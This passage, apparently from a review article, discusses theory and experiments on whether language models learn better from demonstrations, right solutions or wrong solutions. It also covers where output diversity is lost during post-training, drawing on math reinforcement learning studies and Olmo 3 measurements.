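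Suppose, for example, that there is a 1/3 chance that answer 1 is never correct, and that a coin flip for each question decides whether the demonstrator shows answer 2 or 3. On a question that is not in the training data, answer 1 is wrong with probability 1/3. Answer 2 is wrong if answer 1 is always correct (probability 2/3) and the coin chose 3 (probability 1/2), which also gives 1/3. The same holds for answer 3, so no choice has an error probability below 1/3. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 questions, 99 per cent of the questions remain unseen. For any number of demonstrations, a large enough set of questions has the same effect.

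This result depends on a demonstrator who avoids the one informative answer, because a single demonstration of answer 1 would settle the matter as well as the check does. People who write training data can have similar habits. If they are told to always give a definite answer, the dataset can't show whether "I don't know" would have been acceptable.

Hanneke and colleagues also proved that when every question has at most ℓ correct answers, a family of rules is learnable from demonstrations if and only if the overlaps of up to ℓ + 1 of its rules are learnable from full sets of correct answers. Overlaps matter because a demonstrator may show only answers on which several rules agree. The learner can't tell those rules apart, so it has to find answers that satisfy all of them. In the three-answer example, the rule that accepts both 2 and 3 overlaps with any other rule in a single answer, which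 can change arbitrarily from one question to the next, so learning it for one question doesn't help with another.

### Why halving the error can take four times the data

Even when demonstrations are enough, a learner may need far more of them than full sets of correct answers. As the target error ε shrinks, the number of full sets needed grows roughly as 1/ε, while the number of demonstrations can grow as 1/ε^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of correct answers per question. Halving the error takes about twice as many full sets, but it can take four times as many demonstrations when each question has two correct answers, and eight times as many when it has three.

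The construction behind this result is easiest to follow with two answers, 1 and 2. The questions are the squares of an n-by-n grid. For each square, a coin flip picks one answer that is certain to be correct, and the demonstrator always shows that one. The other answer is also correct, unless it is answer 1 and the square is in one hidden column, or it is answer 2 and the square is in one hidden row.

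The demonstrations give no information about where the hidden column and row are. On an unseen square, answer 1 is wrong with probability 1/(2n), because the square must be in the hidden column (probability 1/n) and the coin must have picked 2 (probability 1/2). Answer 2 has the same error. The learner can improve only by seeing more of the n² squares.

A learner with full sets can look for a square where answer 1 is missing from the set. That square must be in the hidden column. About one square in 2n reveals the column this way. Once the learner knows the column, it can answer 2 there and 1 everywhere else, and it will be wrong on at most one square in the whole grid.

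The table shows roughly how many randomly chosen examples each learner needs to halve the error it would have with no data.

| Grid | Target error | Demonstrations | Full sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 by 100 | 0.25% | 6,900 | 140 |
| 200 by 200 | 0.125% | 27,700 | 280 |

These are worst cases. Hanneke and colleagues note that some equally complex families need only about 1/ε demonstrations, and Joshi and colleagues' bound for finite families also grows only as 1/ε. Yes-or-no checks avoid the extra powers of ε, but in Hanneke and colleagues' bounds the number of checks also grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, because the learner proposes answers at random.

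The theory also assumes a fixed limit, ℓ, on the number of correct answers. A paragraph of advice may have millions of acceptable wordings, and the guarantee for demonstrations is useless when ℓ is that large. The grid shows that the gap between demonstrations and full sets can be large, but we can't use it to predict how large the gap is for a chatbot.

When people apply different standards, demonstrations can also fail to show which answers most people accept. Suppose two thirds of graders accept answers 1 and 2 to a question, and the remaining third accept only 3. If each grader demonstrates an answer they accept, choosing evenly when there are two, all three answers appear equally often. The data would look the same if the majority accepted 1 and 3 and the rest only 2, or if the majority accepted 2 and 3 and the rest only 1. Each answer satisfies only a third of the graders in one of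 these cases and two thirds in the other two. Hanneke and colleagues use this ambiguity to prove that, in some problems where no single rule fits everyone, no amount of demonstration data removes the excess error. Asking each grader about one more answer would distinguish the cases.

### Producing valid text from valid examples

An older line of theory concerns what a learner can infer from examples of valid text alone, without questions to answer. A "language" here is any set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. An adversary picks a language K from a list of candidates and shows its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string in K eventually appears. The learner can check whether a string belongs to any given candidate, but it can't ask whether a string belongs to K, as *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) emphasises. It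 also never sees a string marked as invalid.

In 1967, Mark Gold asked whether a learner could eventually name the right language and then stick to it. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates his negative result with sets of integers. Suppose the right set is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards. An adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards". It then adds −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then adds −2, and so on. If the learner ever stops changing its guess in this way, the adversary can make that guess wrong. If the learner never stops, the full list contains every integer, and the learner never settles on the right answer.

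Negative examples remove this difficulty. Suppose every integer eventually appears, correctly labeled as inside or outside K. The learner can always guess the first candidate on its list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of K eventually conflicts with a label, so the guesses settle on K. This works for any countable list of candidates, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

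Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied a version of the task in which the learner doesn't have to name K and only has to produce new strings that belong to it, with no mistakes after some point. If K is all the integers from some starting point up, the learner can add one to the largest number it has seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can succeed at this task for every countable list of infinite languages, using valid examples alone. So in this setting, a learner doesn't need negative examples to stop producing invalid text.

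Their method goes through the candidates it has reached on the list and picks out those that fit the examples so far and lie entirely inside every earlier candidate that also fits. It generates from the last of these. After enough examples, K meets both conditions, and any later candidate that meets them must lie inside K, so everything the learner produces is valid.

The learner's output may lose variety as it draws from smaller and smaller parts of K. In the integer example, it never produces a number below the largest one it has seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the early phase, when the learner's candidate is still too broad, to hallucination, and the later narrowing to mode collapse. They ask whether every successful method must lose variety in this way.

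Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas answered the question later in 2024, in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. They proved that for a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, valid examples alone can't ensure both validity and full range for most collections of languages. For example, a model with both properties must be able to produce −5 if K contains all the integers, but must not produce it if K starts at 0. Choosing correctly would require solving Gold's problem. With correctly labelled negative examples, the model can identify K and then produce all of it without errors.

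In 2025, Amin Karbasi, Omar Montasser, John Sous and Grigoris Velegkas applied the same reasoning to detecting hallucinations. Their detector is given valid examples and a model's outputs, and must decide whether the model produces anything outside K. If the model produces every integer, it hallucinates unless K is the set of all integers, so this is Gold's problem again. They proved that detection is impossible for most collections if the detector trains only on correct statements, but possible for every countable collection if it also trains on statements that experts have labelled incorrect.

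### How far worst-case results apply to real models

These results assume an adversary who chooses both the language and the order of the examples to make learning as hard as possible. People who write demonstrations don't do this, and a pretrained model doesn't start with a list of arbitrary candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan say developers should use the statistical regularities of real text. A base model that has read both the popular misconception about the seasons and its correction has evidence that the learners in these theorems lack.

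The positive results are also idealised. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner eventually stops making mistakes, but it can't detect when it has done so. Prompts make it harder to limit how many examples it needs. Suppose all strings that begin with "a" are valid, while those that begin with "b" must all have odd length or all have even length, and the learner isn't told which. No number of examples that begin with "a" would let it determine how to continue the prompt "b". For an assistant, this means more demonstrations on familiar subjects may not help on a new one.

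The proofs that negative examples help also rest on strong assumptions. The learner must eventually receive a correct label for every string, whereas preference data cover only a small selection of answers and contain labeling errors. The theorems show that correct negative labels can supply missing information, but not that a realistic number of labels is enough.

Relaxing the assumptions can change the results in either direction. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025), a later paper with the same main title as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's, describes two collections of languages that a learner can generate from separately but not when combined. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem implies that the combined collection is uncountable. The example matters little for software, since the languages that computer programs can recognise form a countable collection.

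A more practical limitation is that a learner fails under these theorems if it never stops making mistakes, however rare they become. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a collection where every learner can be made to fail in this sense, but one algorithm makes at most on the order of √t mistakes in its first t outputs. That could mean about 1,000 mistakes in the first million outputs (0.1 per cent) and about 10,000 in the first 100 million (0.01 per cent).

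## Mathematics problems: training on right solutions, wrong solutions or both

Mathematics is convenient for testing whether negative labels help a real model, because a program can check the answers. An ordinary reinforcement learning run makes right solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely at the same time. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) used such a program to train models with each of these two effects separately.

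The training set was 7,500 problems from MATH. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program gave each solution a reward of +1 if its final answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. Right-only training raised the probability of the right solutions and did not use the wrong ones. Wrong-only training lowered the probability of the wrong solutions and never directly raised the probability of a right one. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues also trained on both right and wrong solutions with GRPO, the method that RLCSD builds on. To calculate a solution's credit, GRPO subtracts the average reward of the eight solutions to that problem from the solution's own reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight solutions are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

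Right-only training resembles SFT in that both only raise the probability of good answers. But right-only training is on-policy, so it can only strengthen methods the model already uses occasionally, while a demonstration can show the model a method it would never have tried. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of SFT. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of SFT itself by Xingyu Dang and others, who also found that variety and pass@k fell. They restored both by blending the weights of early and late versions of the model.

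### Results by number of attempts

The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. The table gives its pass@k on the MATH test set.

| Training | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Right solutions only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
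| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 93.6 | 95.5 |

Right-only training made the model much better than the base model at solving a problem on the first attempt, but worse once each had four attempts. Zhu and colleagues report that it falls below the base model beyond 8 attempts, though the crossing point ranges from 4 to 16 depending on the test. Most of the evidence comes from MATH. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, the two models stayed within a point of each other from 16 to 128 attempts and differed by one problem at 256. On AMC23, the base model eventually solved all 40 problems and the right-only model solved 37.

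Wrong-only training almost matched GRPO's first-attempt accuracy, even though it never reinforced a right solution. With 256 attempts per problem, it matched the base model on MATH and solved two more AIME problems. Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell quickly under right-only training but stayed close to the base model's level under wrong-only training.

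The second model, Qwen3-4B, can either reason at length before answering or answer directly, and the researchers trained it in the direct mode. Wrong-only training reached a pass@1 of 94.0 and a pass@64 of 98.0 on MATH, compared with 93.9 and 98.2 for GRPO. Right-only training didn't improve the model. With its reasoning mode switched on, the same model scored 94.5 and 97.8 without this training, so wrong-only training mostly gave the direct mode an ability the model already had.

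### Two kinds of training with the same average effect

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference one token at a time. Suppose the model has sampled token y, and write p(y) for its probability and p(v) for that of any other token v. The two kinds of training change the scores in these directions:

right-only: score of y by +p(y)(1 − p(y)), score of v by −p(y)p(v)

wrong-only: score of y by −p(y)(1 − p(y)), score of v by +p(y)p(v)

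The right-only line is the SFT gradient from the seasons example multiplied by p(y), which reflects how often the model writes y. The training loss divides by the model's earlier probability for y, which cancels p(y) at the start of an update. A right token that the model has sampled therefore gets the same initial gradient as a demonstrated one.

In the paper's illustration, a model working on a word problem has to write a number. "7" is right, "2" could also be right, and "6" is wrong. When the model samples "7", right-only training raises its score and lowers all the others, including that of "2". When the model samples "6", wrong-only training lowers its score and raises all the others, with the largest increases for tokens that were already likely. Suppose "7" has a probability of 0.40, "2" 0.30, "6" 0.20 and one other wrong token 0.10. With the factor cancelled, a step of size 1 on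 "7" lowers the probability of "2" from 0.30 to 0.18, while the same size step on "6" raises it from 0.30 to 0.34.

This seems to explain why right-only training loses variety. But a model doesn't always sample "7" or "6", so the table also shows the average change in each score over everything the model might sample.

| Token | Right-only, after sampling "7" | Right-only, on average | Wrong-only, after sampling "6" | Wrong-only, on average |
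|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7", right | +0.60 | +0.12 | +0.40 | +0.12 |
| "2", also right | −0.30 | +0.09 | +0.30 | +0.09 |
| "6", wrong | −0.20 | −0.14 | −0.80 | −0.14 |
| Other, wrong | −0.10 | −0.07 | +0.10 | −0.07 |

Right-only training maximises the chance of a right answer, and wrong-only training minimises the chance of a wrong one. These chances always add up to one, so the objectives that Zhu and colleagues write down differ only by a constant and are equivalent on average. The two methods' different results must come from learning from eight samples at a time, or from implementation details such as making several updates with each batch.

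Small samples could well be enough to make right-only training lose a right solution. Suppose a model no longer makes mistakes on some problem and divides its attempts equally between two right solutions. If eight samples contain five of one and three of the other, right-only training would make the first more likely in the next round. These shifts average out to zero, but once chance has made one solution rare enough, it stops appearing in the samples and cannot recover. Wrong-only training does nothing here because there are no wrong solutions to penalise.

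*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports this account. It finds that most updates in standard reinforcement learning go to problems the model can already solve. These updates can't add to the set of solvable problems, but they keep concentrating the model's probability. The paper adds that a drop in pass@k at large k doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new, since losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others.

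None of these figures directly measures how varied the right solutions are. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) found that right solutions written after GRPO training were 15 per cent less varied in wording than the comparison model's, although neither model consistently scored higher on pass@8 and pass@32 on GSM8K. The entropy figures suggest that wrong-only training preserves more ways of solving a problem than right-only training does, but the pass@256 figures can't confirm this.

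### When the model rarely gets the answer right

Other groups soon tested whether wrong solutions are enough to train other models. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained three models on a different set of mathematics problems. They compared training on only right or only wrong solutions with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that uses both. Either kind alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but less than both together. Either kind alone worsened a model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one.

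On the third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, right-only training taught the model to guess answers without working them out. Wrong-only training did not improve the model steadily and eventually made it produce garbled text, which Tang and colleagues attribute to probability repeatedly shifting from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. This shift is another side effect of lowering the probability of wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues had seen a milder version, a noticeable decline when wrong-only training continued for hundreds of steps.

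Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, suspected that training on wrong solutions alone works only on tasks the model is already good at. They added SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles their models could hardly solve.

| Model and test | Before training | Right only | Wrong only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 40.8 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles | 1.5 | 24.8 | 1.5 | 42.6 |
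| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics (MATH500) | 32.5 | 35.7 | 36.9 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, logic puzzles | 0.8 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 |

On the puzzles, wrong-only training achieved nothing, while right-only training recovered more than half of the full method's gain. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a puzzle 1 per cent of the time, wrong answer X 60 per cent and wrong answer Y 39 per cent. One step of size 1 against X raises Y to 58 per cent and the right answer only to 1.02 per cent. If the model writes the right answer, one step in its favour raises it to 4.3 per cent. The average effects are still equal, because the right answer turns up only once in a hundred attempts. But the effect of wrong-only training comes from many tiny changes, which can easily get lost among the large shifts between wrong answers.

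Wu and colleagues conclude that training only on right solutions is more robust where a model lacks expertise. Their logic puzzle results support this, but Llama, which they class as weak at mathematics, did slightly better on mathematics problems after training only on wrong solutions than after training only on right ones. A model that solves a third of the problems may already give right answers enough probability that they become more likely when training makes wrong answers less likely.

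They also report that, given the first 60 per cent of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the text word for word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for Llama, so it has probably seen many of the problems before. Zhu and colleagues' main model is closely related to Qwen2.5-7B, so some of the ability that training only on wrong solutions brought out may have been memory. Wu and colleagues don't think memory is the main explanation, because they saw similar patterns on puzzles about unfamiliar operations that neither model could complete from memory.

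The studies agree more about combining right and wrong solutions. When Zhu and colleagues kept the right solutions but gave them a tenth of the usual weight, pass@1 on MATH rose to 76.6 and pass@256 stayed at 96.7. Tang and colleagues tested the same recipe, and it beat GRPO on average for all three of their models, including the one that got worse when trained on only right or only wrong solutions. In their own search, giving right solutions half the weight of wrong ones worked best. These results are fairly good evidence for emphasising wrong solutions, but there is only weak support for dropping the right ones outside the setting where Zhu and colleagues found that it helped.

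### From wrong answers to prohibitions in general

Cheng (2026) argues much more broadly from results like these in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that developers should spend less effort learning what people prefer and more learning what they reject. In Cheng's view, which of two answers is better depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they need, and these factors interact, so no finite set of comparisons can capture them all. Errors and prohibited acts, on this view, are separate items that someone can check one at a time. A new prohibition never allows an answer that an earlier one ruled out, so the set of permitted answers keeps shrinking until nearly anything left in it is acceptable.

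The essay reports no experiments, and its explanation of why wrong-only training works depends on the same condition that was not met on the logic puzzles. Cheng writes that as training eliminates wrong answers, probability moves to what remains, "which is increasingly concentrated around correct responses". That happens if the model already gives right answers a fair share of the probability. Otherwise, training can eliminate one wrong answer after another without reaching a right one, because wrong answers are practically unlimited.

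A single rule against false statements would cover all of them, but a judge who shares the popular misconception would misapply it, just as with pairwise comparisons. Cheng's argument is more convincing for prohibitions that a judge can easily check, such as a ban on revealing private data. Cheng also accepts that prohibitions may not be enough for helpfulness, creativity or tone, where an answer can follow every rule and still be useless.

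Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, tested the two halves of the signal on a task of that kind. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer open-ended medical questions, which have many acceptable answers and no simple check. A mixture of automatic measures scored each answer, partly by its similarity to a reference answer. Answers that scored below the average for their question counted as negative. Under this rule, even if the model writes eight acceptable answers of slightly different quality, some fall below the average and training makes them less likely.

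On one of the two test sets, a language model acting as judge gave the right-only model 0.78, the wrong-only model 0.54 and GRPO 0.65. The right-only model scored lowest on word overlap with the reference answer, at 0.15, compared with 0.19 for both the wrong-only model and GRPO. On the other test set, the judge's scores were much closer together. Zeng and colleagues interpret the lower overlap as a loss of diversity, but a model can give varied answers that overlap little with the reference, or repeat one answer that overlaps a lot. They recommend giving negative answers about five times the weight of positive ones, but the comparison behind that ratio reports only similarity to the reference answer, not the judge's score, on which right-only training had done best.

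### Wrong solutions that contain right steps

All of these methods treat a solution as a single unit. A solution can go wrong in its last line after twenty sound ones, and penalising every token then makes the good steps less likely along with the bad one. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) worked on this problem in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, two years before most of the studies of prohibitions and open-ended answers. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro invent and solve new problems, then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the solutions.

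Imitation alone improved accuracy slowly as data was added. According to the fitted trend, doubling the data cut the error rate by about 10 per cent on GSM8K and 3 per cent on MATH. Training on correct solutions written by the fine-tuned model itself helped as much as doubling the number of problems. But adding more of these solutions to a fixed set of problems could eventually stop helping or even do harm. A solution can reach the right answer despite a false or irrelevant step, and a model trained to imitate the solution learns that step too.

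In work by Setlur and colleagues, wrong solutions helped only if the training identified where they went wrong. When they used DPO to contrast whole right solutions with whole wrong ones, performance largely stopped improving as the data grew. Their better method finds the first step from which the model can be expected to reach a wrong answer, and marks the solution up to that step as worse. This worked as well as imitation would have with eight times as much data. The contrast helped because it showed the model which step to avoid, which a label on the whole solution doesn't do.

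Setlur and colleagues did not try plain SFT on the wrong solutions, saying only that it would encourage the model to make more errors.

### Imitating wrong solutions

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning from Mistakes* and got a result that seems to contradict the prediction. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from OpenMathReasoning, a large mathematics dataset, and sorted the solutions by whether the final answer matched the reference. They then fine-tuned smaller and larger models by ordinary SFT on about 3,600 right solutions, on the same number of wrong ones, or on both. Nothing in the training marked which solutions were wrong. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average scores on mathematics, on general reasoning (three collections of questions, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU), and on two further tests of planning and medical knowledge.

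| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| Right solutions only | 53.5 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Wrong solutions only | 53.5 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| Both | 52.7 | 65.6 | 55.2 |

Whether the model trained on right or wrong solutions made no difference to its mathematics score. On general reasoning, the model trained on wrong solutions scored almost 15 points higher than the one trained on right solutions, and the four other models in the study showed the same pattern, with gaps of 10 to 14 points. Contrast can't explain this, because SFT raised the probability of every wrong solution just as it would have raised that of a right one.

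Tian and colleagues suggest that variety is the reason. They argue that right solutions tend to resemble one another while wrong ones contain many kinds of error, so a model that imitates wrong solutions has to learn patterns of reasoning that hold up across them. Some of their measurements fit this explanation. The training loss fell faster on right solutions early on, as one would expect if they were more repetitive. Models trained on wrong solutions had higher entropy while reasoning, wrote words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often, and had a higher pass@k on tests outside mathematics.

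In related work on reinforcement learning, *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that choosing the best right solutions helped, but choosing wrong solutions by quality did not. The paper reports an average accuracy of 19.3 per cent when training paired the best right solutions with randomly chosen wrong ones, compared with 17.5 per cent when both were chosen at random. Restricting the wrong solutions to one level of quality lowered accuracy to below 17.5 per cent, which the paper attributes to the errors being less varied.

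### Whether the wrong solutions were wrong

Tian and colleagues also had another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, classify each wrong solution by its main error. It put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics solutions in a single category, "Evaluation System", although they present the results as evidence of variety. Gemini's instructions define this category by two subtypes: "Incorrect Ground Truth", where the reference answer was wrong, and "Correct Answer Parsing Error", where the program failed to recognise a correct answer. So according to Gemini's classification, 71 per cent of the supposedly wrong solutions were not wrong.

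Gemini may have misjudged some of them. It had to choose an error from the list, which had no option for an error-free solution, and it might have accepted a convincing wrong solution as right. The paper reports no human check of these labels. Still, Gemini had the reference answer each time and usually judged the solution right. If its judgments were even roughly accurate, the experiment mostly compared two sets of right solutions, one of which the checking program had rejected. This would explain why mathematics scores were the same, and it leaves Setlur and colleagues' prediction largely untested.

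It doesn't explain the gap in general reasoning, but the form of the answers might. A program is most likely to misread a correct answer written in an unusual form, such as a sentence or a list of cases, so the rejected solutions may have ended in more varied ways than the accepted ones. That could matter on multiple-choice tests, where scores seem to depend partly on whether the scoring program can read the form in which a model states its choice. Before training, for instance, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.5 per cent on the harder version of MMLU, far below what random guessing would give.

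In the same model, the gap seems to arise partly because training on rejected solutions did less damage. Its MMLU score fell from 66.5 to 42.0 after training on right mathematics solutions, but only to 62.1 after training on rejected ones. The rejected solutions may also have come from harder problems, since a model is more likely to fail on those, and Tian and colleagues don't report matching the two sets by problem.

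In the same paper, Tian and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 8,700 right and 8,700 wrong solutions to MMLU questions. This is a better test of imitating real errors, because Gemini put only 23 per cent of the wrong solutions under "Evaluation System" and nearly half under logical errors. Qwen2.5-7B's score on general reasoning, now the subject of the training, rose from 44.5 to 65.0 with right solutions and to 62.2 with wrong ones. Imitating mostly genuine errors therefore left the model about three points below where imitating right answers did, which is at least in the direction that Setlur and colleagues predicted.

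The advantage of wrong solutions on other subjects also shrank. Training on wrong MMLU solutions gave the 7-billion-parameter model a mathematics score of 54.1, against 50.4 with right ones. At 14 billion parameters, the model trained on wrong solutions scored one point lower, and at 32 billion the two were level. The large, consistent gap produced by the mathematics solutions did not appear with this dataset, in which most of the errors were real.

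One solution printed in the paper helps explain why solutions with real errors were nearly as good to imitate as right ones. The task is to find a driver's average speed from a graph of the distance travelled between 6 and 11 a.m. The model reads each unit on the vertical axis as 40 miles instead of 20, so its answer is 64 miles per hour, twice the right one. But it reads the other values off the graph consistently, and it correctly treats the graph as a running total and divides distance by time. Because SFT weights every token equally, most of what a model learns from this solution is sound.

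This seems to be common. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), two other models graded the steps of solutions with wrong final answers and found most of the steps correct. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that imitating a stronger model's wrong solutions can work better than imitating right ones written by people. It attributes this to style, because text written by a model is closer to what the trained model would write anyway. Rewording the human solutions to sound more like a model's also improved results. Style of this kind can't explain the differences Tian and colleagues found, because the same model wrote both of their sets. But the result does show that the correctness of the final answer may matter less for imitation than how the rest of the solution is written.

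These tests score only final answers, so they can't show whether a model that imitates flawed reasoning starts to give misleading explanations. They also don't separate the effect of real errors in mathematics from the effect of right answers mislabelled as wrong. Tian and colleagues could separate the two by training on only the 1,061 mathematics solutions in which Gemini found a real error, and comparing the result with training on right solutions to the same problems.

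## Olmo 3: where output diversity is lost

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured more directly how many different good answers a model can still give, which scores for final answers don't measure. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. From each of 13 versions with about 7 billion parameters, they sampled 16 answers per prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries and programs to stories and questions about contested values.

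### Three routes from one base model

The developers trained the Think models to reason at length before answering. SFT used about 2.3 million worked answers from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs came next, then reinforcement learning. The Instruct models answer directly. Their training started from the Think model after its SFT stage and went through the same three stages with different data. Their SFT examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The six RL-Zero models went from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO.

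The main measure is the average distance in meaning between two answers to the same prompt. A separate network represents each answer as a list of numbers, and the distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is zero for answers with the same meaning and close to one for unrelated answers. A second measure, the Vendi score, uses the same lists to estimate the effective number of distinct answers.

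If the 16 answers fall into two unrelated groups of eight, with identical answers within each group, the average distance is 0.53 and the effective number is 2. If 15 answers are identical and one is unrelated to them, the figures are 0.125 and about 1.3. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring, so the results describe only final answers.

### The change at each stage

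The table gives the average change in distance over the 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's figure.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. For stories, it fell from 6.9 to 2.6, even though their wording became more varied over the same training.

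Imitation accounts for nearly all of the diversity lost in Think. In the Instruct row, SFT started from a Think model rather than the base model, and it raised diversity from 38 to 62 per cent of the base model's level. This round of imitation made the answers more varied on 13 of the 15 tasks.

Extra mistakes don't explain all of that gain. On algebra problems, the average distance between right answers was 0.119 in the base model, 0.051 after Think's SFT and 0.110 after Instruct's. Training on Think's demonstrations removed more than half of the variety among right answers, and further training on Instruct's different demonstrations restored most of it. This is strong evidence that SFT doesn't always narrow a model's choice. It fits the SFT loss, which pulls a model towards whatever variety its demonstrations contain.

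### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

Diversity can fall because a model makes fewer different mistakes or because it stops using some of its good answers. To separate the two, Karouzos and colleagues measured the average distance among all answers and among only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers. They count the fall among correct answers as real narrowing and the rest as the removal of errors.

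Suppose a base model gives all four answers about the seasons equally often, and any two different answers are at a distance of 1. The average distance between two sampled answers is 0.75 over all four and 0.5 over the two right ones, A and B. If training removes C and D and keeps A and B equally likely, the overall average falls to 0.5 and the average over right answers stays at 0.5, so the whole loss comes from removing errors. If training leaves only A, both averages fall to zero, and the loss of variety among right answers accounts for 0.5 of the 0.75 lost overall, or two thirds.

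Karouzos and colleagues report that real narrowing made up 83 per cent of the loss on IFEval, 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics, and 38 per cent on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. On HumanEval it made up less than 10 per cent.

The averages printed in the same paper give real narrowing a higher share of the loss on some tasks. On MBPP, the average distance between all answers fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in the final Think model, and the average distance between right answers fell from 0.196 to 0.064. Real narrowing therefore accounts for 65 per cent of the loss in Think, and the same calculation gives 62 per cent for Instruct. That leaves 38 per cent for removed errors in Instruct, which matches the figure reported for real narrowing, so the two components may have been swapped. For IFEval, the printed averages put real narrowing at 91 to 95 per cent. On either set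 of figures, much of the loss on most of these tasks came from right answers becoming more alike.

However, the base model's right answers varied little to begin with. On GSM8K, the effective number of distinct right answers was 1.7 for the base model and 1.3 for the final Think model. These figures may also cover different problems, because a problem counts only if the model answers it correctly at least twice, and the base model probably does so mainly on easier problems.

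Rath and colleagues similarly warn that a higher count of distinct answers in their own comparison of training methods could simply reflect more kinds of wrong answer. Karouzos and colleagues can rule this out only where a program can check the answers, which excludes the tasks where a choice of good answers matters most. On PRISM, a collection of questions about contested values, the final Think model's answers were 78 per cent less varied than the base model's, and nobody knows how many of the missing answers were worth keeping. Some of the lost variety probably came from poor answers, since a language model acting as judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's in 97 per cent of comparisons.

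The least encouraging result came from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, where training made the answers much more uniform but no more accurate. Diversity fell by 79 per cent in Think and 67 per cent in Instruct, while accuracy on a single attempt fell slightly, from 10.0 per cent to 8.6 and 8.1. The share of questions with at least one right answer among the 16 fell from 28.5 per cent to between 19 and 20. Scores this low may reflect strict marking. Taking each model's most common answer lowered accuracy further, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the models settling on the misconceptions being tested.

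### How much the data explain

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that where diversity is lost depends on the make-up of the training data as well as the method. The two routes with SFT support this, since they used the same sequence of methods but the largest effect came at different stages. But nobody varied the data alone. Instruct differs from Think in its starting point, sources and prompts, and its demonstrations contain no reasoning. Any of these differences could have restored diversity.

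Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to use more than two teachers. This is plausible, but Instruct's named teachers are three models from one company. A direct test would train the same base model on the same prompts with answers from one, two and ten teachers. They leave such tests to future work.

RL-Zero is also a weak comparison because training changed its models so little, which partly explains why they kept their diversity. They solved between 50 and 61 per cent of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. The judge rated their stories about equal to the base model's.

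Longer training with rewards for working code raised one RL-Zero model's first-attempt score on HumanEval from 1.6 to 66.5 per cent, and the average distance between its programs rose slightly. But among correct programs, the distance was 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the base model's few correct ones. A separate measure of program structure showed almost no difference. The model's overall diversity therefore came largely from the third of its programs that still failed.

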